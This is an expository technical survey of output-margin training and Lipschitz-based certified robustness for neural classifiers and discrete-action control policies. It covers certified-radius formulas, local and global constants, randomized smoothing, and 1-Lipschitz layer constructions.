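# Output margin as a training signal for robust classifiers and control policies

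## Output margins, perturbations and Lipschitz constants

Output-margin training is a way to build neural networks whose decisions don't change when the input changes slightly. The network scores every available option and chooses the one with the highest score. The output margin is the difference between that score and the next highest. If there is a proven limit on how fast the scores can change with the input, the margin can be used to calculate a distance, and no input change smaller than that distance can alter the decision. Training for larger margins while holding the limit fixed therefore increases the guaranteed distance. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, but the reasoning also applies to control policies that choose from a finite list of actions.

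### Scores and decisions

A classifier takes an input, such as an image stored as a list of pixel values, and computes a score, or logit, for each class. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes, the network computes ten scores and predicts the class with the highest one. During training, the softmax function usually converts the scores into positive probabilities that add up to one, and the cross-entropy loss penalizes the network when the probability of the correct class is low. The softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the decision depends only on the scores.

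A policy with a finite set of actions works the same way. Its input is an observation, for example sensor readings, and each score belongs to an action such as braking or turning left. The policy takes the action with the highest score.

### Perturbations and how to measure them

A perturbation is a change added to the input. It is adversarial if someone has chosen it to alter the decision. Spam filters met this problem early, because senders rewrite their messages until the filter lets them through. In the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) trace the systematic study of adversarial perturbations to two groups. Battista Biggio and co-workers showed in 2013 that small, deliberate changes could defeat support vector machines and neural networks. Christian Szegedy and co-workers independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and named the altered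 inputs adversarial examples. Many of these changes are too small for a person to see. Finding one takes little computation, though random noise of the same size rarely alters the decision.

The size of a perturbation is measured with a norm. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the standard definitions. The l2 norm is Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each coordinate. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change in any single coordinate.

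The choice of norm matters because a guarantee in one norm can be weak in another. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. Adding 1/255, the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, to every number gives a perturbation with l-infinity size 0.004 and l2 size 0.22. Changing just one number by 0.22 gives the same l2 size but an l-infinity size 55 times larger.

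Lipschitz-based work mostly uses the l2 norm. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) lists the perturbation sizes customary at the time as 0.3 and 1.58 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 36/255, or about 0.14, for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure is smaller than the one-step change to every color value described above, so these guarantees are modest.

### The output margin

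The output margin has two slightly different definitions, because the correct answer is available in training and usually missing afterwards. In training, the margin is the score of the correct class minus the best score among all the others:

M(x) = f_y(x) − max f_j(x), with j ranging over every class except y,

where f_j(x) is the score of class j on input x and y is the correct class. The competing class with the highest score is the runner-up. A negative margin means that the network has misclassified the input. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, call this quantity the prediction margin. Once the network is in use there is no label to compare with, and the margin becomes the highest score minus the second highest, which is the definition in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022). This version is never negative.

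Suppose a network scores an image 4.0 for cat, 3.1 for dog and −2.0 for truck. In use, the margin is 0.9. The training margin is also 0.9 if the image shows a cat, but −0.9 if it shows a dog. A margin computed without the label can therefore support a claim that the decision is stable, but not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that a model that is confidently wrong on an input may be provably wrong throughout that input's neighborhood.

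The size of the margin alone gives no information about robustness. Multiplying every score in the example by 10 changes the scores to 40, 31 and −20 and raises the margin from 0.9 to 9. But the same class still has the highest score on every input, so the decision boundary, the set of inputs where the top two scores tie, does not move, and the image stays the same distance from it.

Ng and Ma (2019), in *CS229 Lecture Notes*, consider a linear classifier, which computes w·x + b and predicts according to the sign. Doubling w and b doubles what they call the functional margin but changes no prediction. To fix this, they suggest normalizing, for instance by requiring w to have length 1. The margin then equals the distance from the input to the decision boundary, called the geometric margin.

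Deep networks can also scale up their scores, and ordinary training encourages this because it minimizes cross-entropy. On images that the network already classifies correctly, scaling up the scores lowers the cross-entropy without improving robustness. In the example, multiplying the scores by ten raises the softmax probability of "cat" from about 71% to about 99.99%.

### The Lipschitz constant

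What the geometric margin does for a linear classifier, the Lipschitz constant does for a network. It is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′, where f(x) is the whole list of scores. An engineer might call it the worst-case gain. If L is 5, then moving the input by a distance of 0.1 moves the scores by at most 0.5. The constant depends on the norm, so it needs a stated norm just as a perturbation does.

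Multiplying all the scores by 10 multiplies both the margin and the Lipschitz constant L by 10, so their ratio doesn't change. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) shows this for temperature scaling, a common way of correcting a network's confidence after training by dividing every score by one number. The division scales the margin and L by the same factor, so it can correct the confidence without changing the guaranteed distance.

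A small Lipschitz constant is therefore not strictly necessary. In *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants*, Losch, Stutz and colleagues (2023) stress that a network with a large constant can have the same guarantee if its margins are correspondingly large. Most designers nevertheless fix the scale in advance by building a 1-Lipschitz network, whose constant cannot exceed 1. This also avoids having to find L for an arbitrary network. Finding it exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in general. An upper bound is easy to compute, but for ordinary networks it is usually far too large to be useful.

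Brau and colleagues show the difference by comparing an ordinary ResNet-56, a widely used 56-layer image classifier, with a 1-Lipschitz network on a single CIFAR-10 photograph. They plotted how each network's margin changes as the image moves away from the original, both in the direction in which the margin initially falls fastest and in a random direction perpendicular to it. The ResNet-56's margin falls from 10.2 to zero within an l2 distance of about 0.07, an average of roughly 146 per unit of distance. The 1-Lipschitz network's margin can fall by at most √2, about 1.41, per unit of distance, and its guarantee for the same photograph extends to a distance of about 0.24.

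A guarantee of 0.24 requires a margin of only about 0.34. The other network's margin is therefore about thirty times smaller than the ResNet-56's, yet it protects the decision over more than three times the distance. The true difference in distance may be larger, because 0.24 is a proven minimum for that network, whereas the ResNet-56's decision has already reached a tie at 0.07. One photograph cannot show how often this happens across a dataset, but it does show that robustness cannot be inferred from the margin alone.

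### Radii and accuracies

The robust radius of an input is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the decision. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) defines it this way for classifiers, where the decision is the predicted class. Computing it exactly is NP-hard for neural networks, so in practice researchers bound it from above and below. An attack searches for a perturbation that changes the decision. The size of any such perturbation is an upper bound on the robust radius, but a failed attack gives no bound, since a better one might have succeeded. A certified radius is a proven lower bound on the robust radius, computed here by dividing the margin by a multiple of the Lipschitz constant.

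Robustness and certifiability are separate properties. A network trained on heavily altered images may be very hard to fool even if there is no way to prove it. For a linear classifier, the exact distance from an input to the decision boundary is easy to calculate, but that distance can be tiny.

Three percentages summarize performance over a whole test set. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed inputs that the network classifies correctly. Certified robust accuracy (CRA), which some papers call verified-robust accuracy, is the share that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that the network still classifies correctly under the attacks the testers tried. The true robust accuracy lies between CRA and empirical robust accuracy.

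The CIFAR-10 results of Leino and colleagues show that clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and CRA can differ widely. At a radius of 36/255, a conventionally trained network had a clean accuracy of 85.7%, an accuracy of 31.9% under a standard gradient-based attack, and a CRA of zero. A network that they trained for certification scored 77.0%, 69.2% and 58.4%. True robust accuracy lies between the last two figures, so it could be anywhere from 0 to 31.9% for the conventional network and from 58.4% to 69.2% for the certified one. Training for certification lowered clean accuracy by 8.7 points.

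Other methods also aim for robustness. Adversarial training trains the network on perturbed examples, which often improves robustness considerably but doesn't guarantee it. Formal verifiers can prove that a decision is stable, but the computation they need grows quickly with the size of the network. Randomized smoothing takes a majority vote over the network's predictions on many noisy copies of the input, and its guarantee holds only with high probability.

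The Lipschitz approach is fast because, once L is known, a single evaluation of the network yields both the decision and the certificate. Leino and colleagues certified the entire CIFAR-10 test set in 0.4 seconds. A method based on convex relaxation, a simplified form of verification, took about 42 minutes, and randomized smoothing took about ten hours. Smoothing certified more of the images (64.2%, against 58.4% for the Lipschitz method), but its sampling time is a serious drawback for a controller that has to act many times a second.

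### From support vector machines to 1-Lipschitz networks

Researchers sought large margins long before deep learning. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, built on a 1965 result about the "optimal hyperplane", the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes, and on a 1992 technique for drawing such boundaries in very high-dimensional spaces. They aimed for accuracy on unseen data and did not consider resistance to tampering. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, turned the gap between scores into a guarantee for individual inputs by dividing it by a bound on how fast the difference between two scores can change near the input. They derived this guarantee for kernel methods, the family that includes support vector machines, and for networks with only one hidden layer, because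 the computation grew rapidly with depth. They considered a single Lipschitz constant for the whole input space much too crude, since their local bounds were up to eight times smaller. A year later, Tsuzuku and colleagues made the single constant workable for deep networks by training for it. During training, their method adds an amount proportional to the estimated constant to the score of every wrong class, so the correct class has to win by a clear margin. On a small network, the median certified radius was 0.012 after ordinary training and 1.02 after theirs.

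Networks with the limit built into their structure have largely replaced those early models. Losch and colleagues credit new activation functions (the nonlinear steps between layers) that do not weaken the training signal, and architectures that guarantee a constant of 1. These networks are usually built from orthogonal layers, which preserve Euclidean length, or close approximations to them. For years, most had 32 million parameters or fewer. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled the design to between one and two billion parameters and raised CRA on ImageNet, a large photographic benchmark, by up to eight percentage points at a radius of 1. Versions of the handicap in the loss, which was made for the early models, are still used to train 1-Lipschitz models.

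## Computing a certified radius from the margin

The decision changes only when a competing score reaches the top one, so the certified radius depends on how fast the two scores can approach each other as the input changes.

### The basic argument

Suppose that each score, taken separately, has a Lipschitz constant of at most L. A perturbation of size r can then lower the top score by at most L·r and raise any other score by at most L·r. In the worst case both happen at once, and the gap shrinks by 2L·r. To produce a tie it must shrink by the whole margin, so r has to be at least

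certified radius = margin / (2L).

The radius guaranteed against the runner-up also holds against every lower-ranked class, because the scores of those classes are further below the top score and have the same Lipschitz constant. If the constants differ, the gap between the scores of classes i and j shrinks by at most K_i + K_j per unit of input distance. Leino and colleagues start from this form of the bound.

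A 1-Lipschitz network usually comes with a stronger guarantee, because its limit applies to the whole list of scores at once. In the l2 norm, if the top score falls by a and a competitor rises by b, then a² + b² can be at most (L·r)². The top score can fall by the full L·r only if the competitor stays still. The two approach each other fastest when they share the movement equally, with a = b = L·r/√2, and the gap then shrinks by √2·L·r. The radius becomes

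certified radius = margin / (√2·L),

which is 41% larger than before. Tsuzuku and colleagues proved this version and based their training method on it. A binary classifier with a single score, whose sign decides the class, needs no such factor. Its certified radius is the absolute value of the score divided by L.

In all these formulas, L can be any upper bound on the true Lipschitz constant. A loose bound gives a radius that is smaller than necessary but still valid, while the guarantee no longer holds if L is below the true constant.

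### Why the factor depends on the norm

Luo and colleagues give the general formula for an l_p norm:

certified radius = margin / (2^(1−1/p)·L),

where L limits the l_p size of the change in the scores per unit of l_p change in the input. The factor is 1 for p = 1, √2 for p = 2 and 2 for l-infinity, where 1/p counts as zero.

The result depends on the norm because each norm combines changes to different scores differently. The l1 norm sums the absolute changes, so the more the top score falls, the less its competitor can rise. The l-infinity norm records only the largest change, so both scores can move by the full L·r, as they can when each is bounded separately. The proof applies Hölder's inequality to the gap between two scores, which is the dot product of the score vector with a vector that has one +1, one −1 and zeros elsewhere. The inequality limits the gap's rate of change to L times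 the second vector's dual norm l_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. That norm is 2^(1/q), which equals 2^(1−1/p).

A network with scores 1.9, 1.2 and 0.4 has a margin of 0.7, the difference between the top two scores. If its Lipschitz constant is 1 in the l2 norm, the certified radius is 0.7/√2, or about 0.495. If the constant is 1 in the l-infinity norm, the radius is 0.7/2, or 0.35.

The second figure, though smaller, is the stronger guarantee for an image because it allows every pixel value to change by up to 0.35 at once. A network with a constant of 1 in the l2 norm generally has a larger constant in the l-infinity norm. Its l2 radius still gives some protection against l-infinity perturbations, because a change of size s in each of d coordinates has an l2 length of s·√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, an l2 radius of 0.495 guarantees an l-infinity radius of only 0.0089, a little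 over two steps of an 8-bit color value.

Tsuzuku and colleagues converted their median l2 radius of 1.02 this way and got 0.036 in the l-infinity norm. On the same network design, a slower method that Kolter and Wong had developed for l-infinity perturbations protected more than 94% of examples against perturbations of size up to 0.1.

### A separate constant for each competitor

A single constant has to cover the pair of classes whose scores can approach each other fastest, and this makes the radius too small wherever other pairs are slower. Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, therefore use a separate constant for each pair. If y is the predicted class and L_yj is the Lipschitz constant of the difference f_y − f_j, then

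certified radius = the smallest value of (f_y(x) − f_j(x)) / L_yj over all competitors j.

With this formula, a class other than the runner-up can limit the radius. Suppose a network's scores are 1.9, 1.2 and 1.0. The runner-up is 0.7 behind, and if the constant for that pair is 1.4, its score cannot reach the top score within a distance of 0.50. The third class is 0.9 behind, but if its constant is 2.0, its score could reach the top score at 0.45. The certified radius is therefore 0.45. A single constant for all pairs would have to be 2.0, and dividing the margin of 0.7 by it would give only 0.35.

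The network's last layer gives a convenient way to compute these constants. In most classifiers, each class's score is a weighted sum of the same features, with a separate weight vector for each class. To get the constant for a pair of classes, Tsuzuku and colleagues multiply the Lipschitz constant of everything before the last layer by the distance between the two weight vectors. If the weight vectors have length 1 and the earlier layers have a constant of 1, perpendicular vectors give a pair constant of √2, the factor derived above for the l2 norm. Opposite vectors give 2, the worst case for scores with separate limits. Vectors 60 degrees apart give 1, so two classes with similar weights get a larger radius from the same gap.

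A standard form of the check now uses a separate Lipschitz constant for each pair of classes. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) describes it for a required radius ε. An input passes if the gap between its top score and each competing class's score exceeds ε times the constant for that pair. The check takes milliseconds per input. The formula assumes exact arithmetic, so rounding errors in a real computer can occasionally make a certificate false.

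### When the certificate equals the true distance

The pairwise formula is exact for a linear classifier. Hein and Andriushchenko showed that because the difference between two scores has a constant gradient, a perturbation of exactly the certified size can make the scores tie. The certified radius is then the geometric margin of a support vector machine, extended to several classes.

Curved boundaries can have exact certificates too. A signed distance function scores each input by its Euclidean distance from the decision boundary, positive for one class and negative for the other. Its slope is 1 almost everywhere, the steepest a 1-Lipschitz function can have. Dividing the absolute score by the Lipschitz constant, 1, therefore gives a certified radius equal to the exact distance. An attacker can also reach the boundary in a single step along the gradient, with a length equal to the absolute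 score.

*Pay attention to your loss* proves that practically any binary decision boundary has a 1-Lipschitz score function of this kind. The Lipschitz limit therefore restricts how steep the scores are, but not the shape of the boundary. The signed distance function for the most accurate possible classifier would give the largest certificates available at that accuracy, but that classifier is unknown, so training can only approximate the function.

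In many places, the score of an ordinary 1-Lipschitz network changes by less than 1 per unit of distance. If the score rises from 0 at the decision boundary to 0.5 at an input one unit away, the certified radius is 0.5, half the true distance to the boundary.

### Why it usually falls short

Tsuzuku and colleagues split the shortfall between the certified radius and the true distance to the decision boundary into three parts. The computed bound may exceed the true global Lipschitz constant, the global constant may exceed the steepest slope near the input, and the local slope may overstate how quickly the margin shrinks on the way to the boundary. They estimated each part as a ratio, where 1 would mean no loss.

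| Source of the shortfall | Ordinary training | Lipschitz-margin training |
|---|---|---|
| Computed bound against true global constant | 39.9 | 1.42 |
| Global constant against local constant | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| Distance found by an attack against the best radius from a local constant | 1.82 | 1.15 |

The ratios for the ordinary network multiply to about 82, so its certified radius was little more than 1% of the distance at which the attack succeeded. Almost all of this gap came from the computed bound. After training that kept the bound small, the median ratio of the attack's distance to the certified radius was 1.72. These figures are estimates, because the true constants were approximated from the largest gradients found and the attack may have missed closer adversarial examples.

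The last row shows a loss that remains even if the constant is exact. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (Leino, 2023) traces part of this loss to corners in the decision boundary. In an example with two inputs, one class has a fixed score of 0 and the other has the score max(x1, x2). The boundary consists of two half-lines that meet at a right angle at the origin. The constant is exactly 1, so the certified radius of the point (0.3, 0.3) is 0.3, but the nearest point on the boundary, the corner, is 0.42 away.

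The gap grows with the number of dimensions. Where d perpendicular surfaces meet, the true distance can be √d times the certified radius. Leino also considers the small cube of points opposite such a corner, with sides of length ε. None of these points can be certified at radius ε. In two dimensions, 79% of them are within ε of the boundary. By the same formula, the share in ten dimensions is about 0.25%, so nearly all the uncertified points are robust at that radius.

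Most networks in this field are piecewise linear, so their scores consist of flat pieces joined at edges. The points with a given score also form flat pieces, which run parallel to the sides of a corner in the decision boundary. The points at a given distance from the corner form an arc, which only a curved score function can match exactly. Leino proves that certificates from a global Lipschitz constant can be exact if training can choose any Lipschitz function, but cannot always be exact for piecewise-linear networks.

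A larger network can approximate the arc with many small pieces. In Leino's two-dimensional test, two hidden neurons were enough to draw an ideal boundary, but it took 200 to certify nearly all the points around it. This small test provides little evidence of how much extra capacity a large image classifier would need. Training also rewards rounded-off scores only near training examples, so new inputs near other corners may remain uncertified. Leino suggests smooth activation functions as a remedy.

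### Global and local constants

The Lipschitz constants so far have been global, so they hold between any two inputs. A certificate needs a limit only near the input being certified. A local Lipschitz constant limits the rate of change within a ball around that input, and it can never exceed the global constant.

A local certificate cannot extend beyond the ball, because the scores may change faster outside it. Hein and Andriushchenko therefore take the smaller of the ball's radius R and the gap divided by the local constant, and choose the R that makes this value largest. Suppose the gap is 0.7 and the constant for the pair is 0.5 within a distance of 0.6, 0.7 within a distance of 1, and 1.4 globally. The smaller ball gives a certified radius of 0.6, because 0.7/0.5 is 1.4, which exceeds the ball's radius. The ball of radius 1 gives 1.0, and the global constant gives 0.5.

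Using a local Lipschitz constant instead of a global one can substantially increase the certified radius of a network that is already trained. For an MNIST example, *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (2020) reports a global constant of about 14.4 and a certified radius of 0.028, which is 53% smaller than the radius from the local constant. Hein and Andriushchenko expected the difference to persist in good classifiers because they pictured the ideal robust classifier as nearly flat within each class, with sharp transitions between classes. A global constant would then reflect only the transitions.

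Leino and colleagues reply that a function can make the same decisions without such a shape. If local Lipschitz constants certify a finite set of points at radius ε, any two of those points with different predicted classes must be more than 2ε apart. Another function can therefore place its boundary halfway between them, with a score that rises at a constant rate with distance from the boundary. Its global constant certifies all the same points. Their theorem proves that this function exists, but training may not find it.

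Their measurements show that training closes part of the gap between the computed global bound and the network's actual slopes. For their CIFAR-10 network, the computed bound was 15.8. A search for steep places showed that the true global constant was at least 11.0, and the largest local slopes found near the test images averaged 3.7. In an ordinary network, the global bound was on the order of ten million, and the corresponding local average was 96. Tightening the bound from 15.8 to 11.0 would have raised CRA from 58% to 64%.

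The global bound nevertheless did better than BCP, a competing method that used local bounds. The global approach reached a CRA of 58.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 51.3% for BCP, and took 6.9 seconds per pass through the training data instead of 47.5. The two methods also differed in training objective and activation functions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the bound. Much of the computation that local bounds require is unavoidable, though, because every new input needs its own calculation, whereas a global bound can be computed once and stored.

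*Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (2021) argues that local bounds are worth the extra computation because training with global bounds lowers clean accuracy considerably. It offers a local bound that takes less computation than earlier ones and works during training. Earlier methods with reasonably tight local bounds were typically practical only for small networks that had already been trained. The local Lipschitz constant can also be estimated by sampling gradients near the input. As Luo and colleagues note, this gives no formal certificate, since the sample may miss the point where the gradient is largest.

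### The link to randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing, the majority vote over noisy copies of an input, follows the same rule once its probabilities are put on a different scale. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. Let p_A be the probability that the network assigns a noisy copy to the winning class, and p_B the probability for the runner-up. Let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which turns a probability of 0.5 into 0 and a probability of 0.9 into 1.28. After this transformation each class's probability has an l2 Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whatever network is underneath. Putting that constant into margin/(2L) gives

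certified radius = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With σ = 0.25 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.32. A flat boundary between two classes shows why the transformation is the right one. If an input is at distance D from the boundary, a noisy copy stays on the correct side with probability Φ(D/σ). The transformation turns this probability into D/σ, so the formula returns exactly D. Averaging over noise also rounds off the corners of a piecewise-linear network, and Leino suggests that this may be one reason smoothing certifies more images than Lipschitz methods do.

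The certificate applies to the majority vote, not the original network. The exact probabilities are unknown, so they must be estimated from samples, with an allowance for sampling error. Leino and colleagues report that this takes up to 100,000 samples per input and that the usual error rate is around 0.1%, so a test set with thousands of images will probably include some false certificates.

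## Keeping the Lipschitz constant bounded during training

Training has to enlarge the margin without letting the Lipschitz constant grow with it. Designers control the constant one layer at a time. If one layer multiplies distances by at most L₁ and the next by at most L₂, the two together multiply them by at most L₁·L₂. For a network with K layers, this gives the product bound:

L ≤ L₁ · L₂ · … · L_K.

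In the l2 norm, a linear layer's Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector and equals its largest singular value. Common activation functions have a constant of 1, so multiplying the spectral norms of the weight matrices gives a certified upper bound on the whole network's constant, as *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) explains.

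Small excesses over 1 in each layer's Lipschitz constant compound quickly. Ten layers with a constant of 1.2 each give a bound of 6.2, so the certified radius for a given margin is 6.2 times smaller than if every layer had a constant of 1.

### Why the product bound is often loose

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is exact only if some change to the input gets the maximum stretch in every layer. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the bound for the pair is 4. But together they return the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. With ten such layers, the bound is 1,024 and the true constant is still 1.

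Activation functions can widen the gap between the product bound and the true Lipschitz constant. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, give the example of a neuron that computes y = ReLU(1000x), followed by one that computes ReLU(−1000y). The product bound is one million, but the output is always zero because y is never negative. They also cite gaps measured in real networks, from a factor of 100 to more than 10²⁰.

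Orthogonal layers avoid the mismatch between directions because an orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, so it stretches no direction more than another. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so the Lipschitz bound of 1 is exact for any stack of them. Activation functions between the layers can still make the bound loose.

Researchers have also developed tighter bounds for networks that are already trained. SeqLip accounts for how closely the most-stretched directions of neighboring layers line up. LipSDP uses the limits on the slope of functions like ReLU, which always lies between 0 and 1. For ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x), adding the two slopes gives a bound of 5, but neither term decreases as x grows, so the bound can be lowered to 3. LipSDP turns such constraints into a semidefinite program, an optimization problem over matrices that requires a lot of computation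 for large networks.

Some of the product bound's looseness comes from how the weights are scaled. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number changes the bound but not the network's output. Kuang and colleagues tested this on a three-layer MNIST network with a product bound of 26.8. A semidefinite method called ECLipsE lowered the bound to 17.9 in nearly five minutes. Rescaling the neurons alone lowered it to 21.9 in 31 seconds, more than half of ECLipsE's reduction.

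A better bound on the Lipschitz constant gives a larger certificate for the same network, but it does not move the decision boundary away from the data. Brau and colleagues therefore concentrate on methods that limit the constant during training. They group these methods by whether the limit is applied in the loss, the layer's formula, or the optimizer.

### Penalties on the weights

The simplest method adds a term to the training loss that grows as a weight matrix W moves away from orthogonality. Moustapha Cisse and co-workers introduced it in 2017 under the name Parseval networks. In the notation of Brau and colleagues, the penalty is

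R(W) = (β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where I is the identity matrix, β sets the strength of the penalty, and the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries. The penalty is zero exactly when WᵀW = I, which is the definition of an orthogonal matrix.

With a suitable step size, gradient descent on this penalty alone is a known algorithm for finding an orthogonal matrix. Each step replaces W with W·(I + ½(I − WᵀW)), which changes a singular value s into s(3 − s²)/2. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.975 and 0.999. Convergence is fast if the singular values start between 0 and 1.

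During real training, the penalty competes with the classification loss, and there is only time for a few of these steps after each weight update, so the matrices end up only approximately orthogonal. If the Lipschitz constant of each of 32 layers exceeds 1 by 1%, the product bound rises to 1.37. Convolutional layers apply the same small grid of weights, called the kernel, at every position in an image. For these layers, the penalty is also no longer guaranteed to converge.

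Another option is to penalize an estimate of the Lipschitz constant, as Leino and colleagues did in their globally robust networks. The estimate usually comes from power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by W and Wᵀ until it points in the direction W stretches most. Brau and colleagues warn that power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping early can make a certificate false. Gram iteration, which works on the whole matrix, approaches the norm from above and avoids the problem.

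Penalties take little extra code and don't restrict the architecture. They suit a designer who wants a smoother network, or who is willing to compute a sound upper bound on the Lipschitz constant after training and use that bound for certification instead of 1.

### Layers that are 1-Lipschitz for any parameters

A parameterization removes the conflict between the two goals. The optimizer adjusts a matrix of free parameters θ, and a fixed formula Φ converts θ into the layer's weights, W = Φ(θ). The formula ensures that W has no singular value above 1, whatever θ is. Ordinary gradient descent then works, but every training step has to evaluate Φ and differentiate through it. In most designs, W can be computed once after training and stored.

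Dividing a matrix by its spectral norm is one such formula. It sets the largest singular value to 1 but may leave the others far below 1, in which case the layer shrinks most changes to its input and the product bound becomes loose again. Most later designs are meant to bring all the singular values close to 1.

#### The Cayley transform

The Cayley layer, which Asher Trockman and Zico Kolter introduced in 2021, starts from a skew-symmetric matrix, one whose transpose is its negative. Subtracting the transpose from any square matrix gives one: A = θ − θᵀ. The weights, in the form that Prach, Brau and colleagues, in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, use, are

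W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

The eigenvalues of a real skew-symmetric matrix A are imaginary or zero, so I + A has no zero eigenvalue and its inverse always exists. Since Aᵀ = −A, transposing I − A gives I + A. The factors in WᵀW commute and cancel, leaving the identity.

In two dimensions, A has one free number, a, and W is a rotation by 2 arctan(a). If a is 1, the rotation is 90 degrees. A half turn would need an infinite a, so the formula cannot produce every orthogonal matrix, though it can get arbitrarily close to any rotation.

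Convolutions are harder, because making the kernel orthogonal does not make the convolution orthogonal. Trockman and Kolter solved this with the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves. If the image wraps around at its edges, a convolution acts on each frequency separately and multiplies the channels at that frequency by a small matrix. Making each of these matrices orthogonal makes the whole convolution orthogonal. This requires one matrix inversion per frequency at every training step, and an image of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 frequencies.

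#### Almost-orthogonal layers

The almost-orthogonal Lipschitz layer, or AOL, of Bernd Prach and Christoph Lampert needs no inverse and no Fourier transform. It takes any matrix P and multiplies each column by a number that is small enough to guarantee the limit. The weights are W = PD, where D is a diagonal matrix with entries

D_ii = (Σ_j |PᵀP|_ij)^(−1/2).

The entries of PᵀP are the dot products between the columns of P. If the columns are perpendicular, only the diagonal entries are nonzero, and D scales every column to length 1. If the columns overlap, D shrinks them further.

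Each diagonal entry of the matrix D⁻² − PᵀP is at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, and a symmetric matrix with this property has no negative eigenvalues. Therefore WᵀW = D·PᵀP·D has no eigenvalue above 1, so W has no singular value above 1.

For example, let P have the columns (1, 0) and (1, 1). The row sums of |PᵀP| are 2 and 3, so D scales the columns by 0.71 and 0.58. The resulting layer has singular values of 1 and 0.41, so it satisfies the limit but shrinks changes in one direction by more than half. This happens because the columns of P are far from perpendicular. Training tends to correct this. Hu and colleagues report that AOL layers are nearly orthogonal by the end of training, even if they did not start that way.

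#### Block reflectors

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, build an orthogonal matrix from a smaller set of parameters. Let V be a matrix with m rows and n columns, where n is less than m and no column is a combination of the others. The weights are

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

The product V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ projects a vector onto the column space of V. Subtracting the projection once removes the vector's component in that space, and subtracting it again restores the component with its sign reversed. The rest of the vector doesn't change, so the result is a mirror image with the same length.

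The formula only requires inverting an n-by-n matrix, which saves computation if n is much smaller than m. A square V with independent columns would be useless because the formula would always return −I. Every block reflector is symmetric, so a single layer cannot represent, for example, a 30-degree rotation. In the reported experiments, deep networks of block reflectors still performed about as well as networks built from more flexible layers.

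Convolutional block reflectors also use the Fourier transform, but they need much less memory than earlier designs. Lai and colleagues put different types of layer into the same architecture and, where necessary, reduced the number of main convolutional layers until the network fit in memory. They could fit 12 block reflector layers, 6 Cayley layers, or only 2 layers of a design called LOT.

#### Other constructions and their costs

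LOT computes V(VᵀV)^(−1/2), which is always orthogonal, and approximates the inverse square root with ten steps of Newton's method. Skew orthogonal convolution (SOC) uses the exponential of a skew-symmetric kernel and truncates the infinite series for the exponential to five terms during training and twelve at inference. BCOP builds an orthogonal kernel from several small orthogonal matrices. Another method gets an orthogonal matrix from a Cholesky decomposition.

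Approximation errors can break the Lipschitz guarantee. Lai and colleagues found that LOT lost its orthogonality when they started training from a common random initialization, and they cite earlier work in which SOC layers exceeded the Lipschitz limit because the series was truncated. Cayley, AOL and block reflector layers have no approximation error apart from rounding.

The convex potential layer (CPL) builds the activation function into the formula. With an activation function σ whose slope lies between 0 and 1, such as ReLU, it computes

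x − (2/‖W‖²) · Wᵀσ(Wx + b).

CPL is a residual layer, which adds a correction to its input. In an ordinary residual layer, adding a 1-Lipschitz correction can double the distance between two inputs. The CPL correction instead subtracts between zero and two times a change in any direction, so the output never changes by more than the input. The SLL layer replaces the spectral norm in the CPL formula with an AOL-style rescaling. The Sandwich layer builds the constraints of LipSDP into its weights.

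Prach and colleagues give formulas for the computing resources that several designs need. The table applies them to one layer with 64 channels, a 3-by-3 kernel (about 37,000 weights) and a 32-by-32 image. The table's figures are approximate because the formulas keep only the largest terms.

| Layer | Multiply-adds to prepare the weights | Numbers stored to prepare the weights | Work per input after training |
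|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 21 million | 0.18 million | One convolution |
| SLL | 21 million | 0.18 million | Two convolutions |
| CPL | 38 million | 0.10 million | Two convolutions |
| Cayley | 268 million | 6.3 million | Fourier transforms and matrix products |
| LOT | 10.7 billion | 168 million | Fourier transforms and matrix products |

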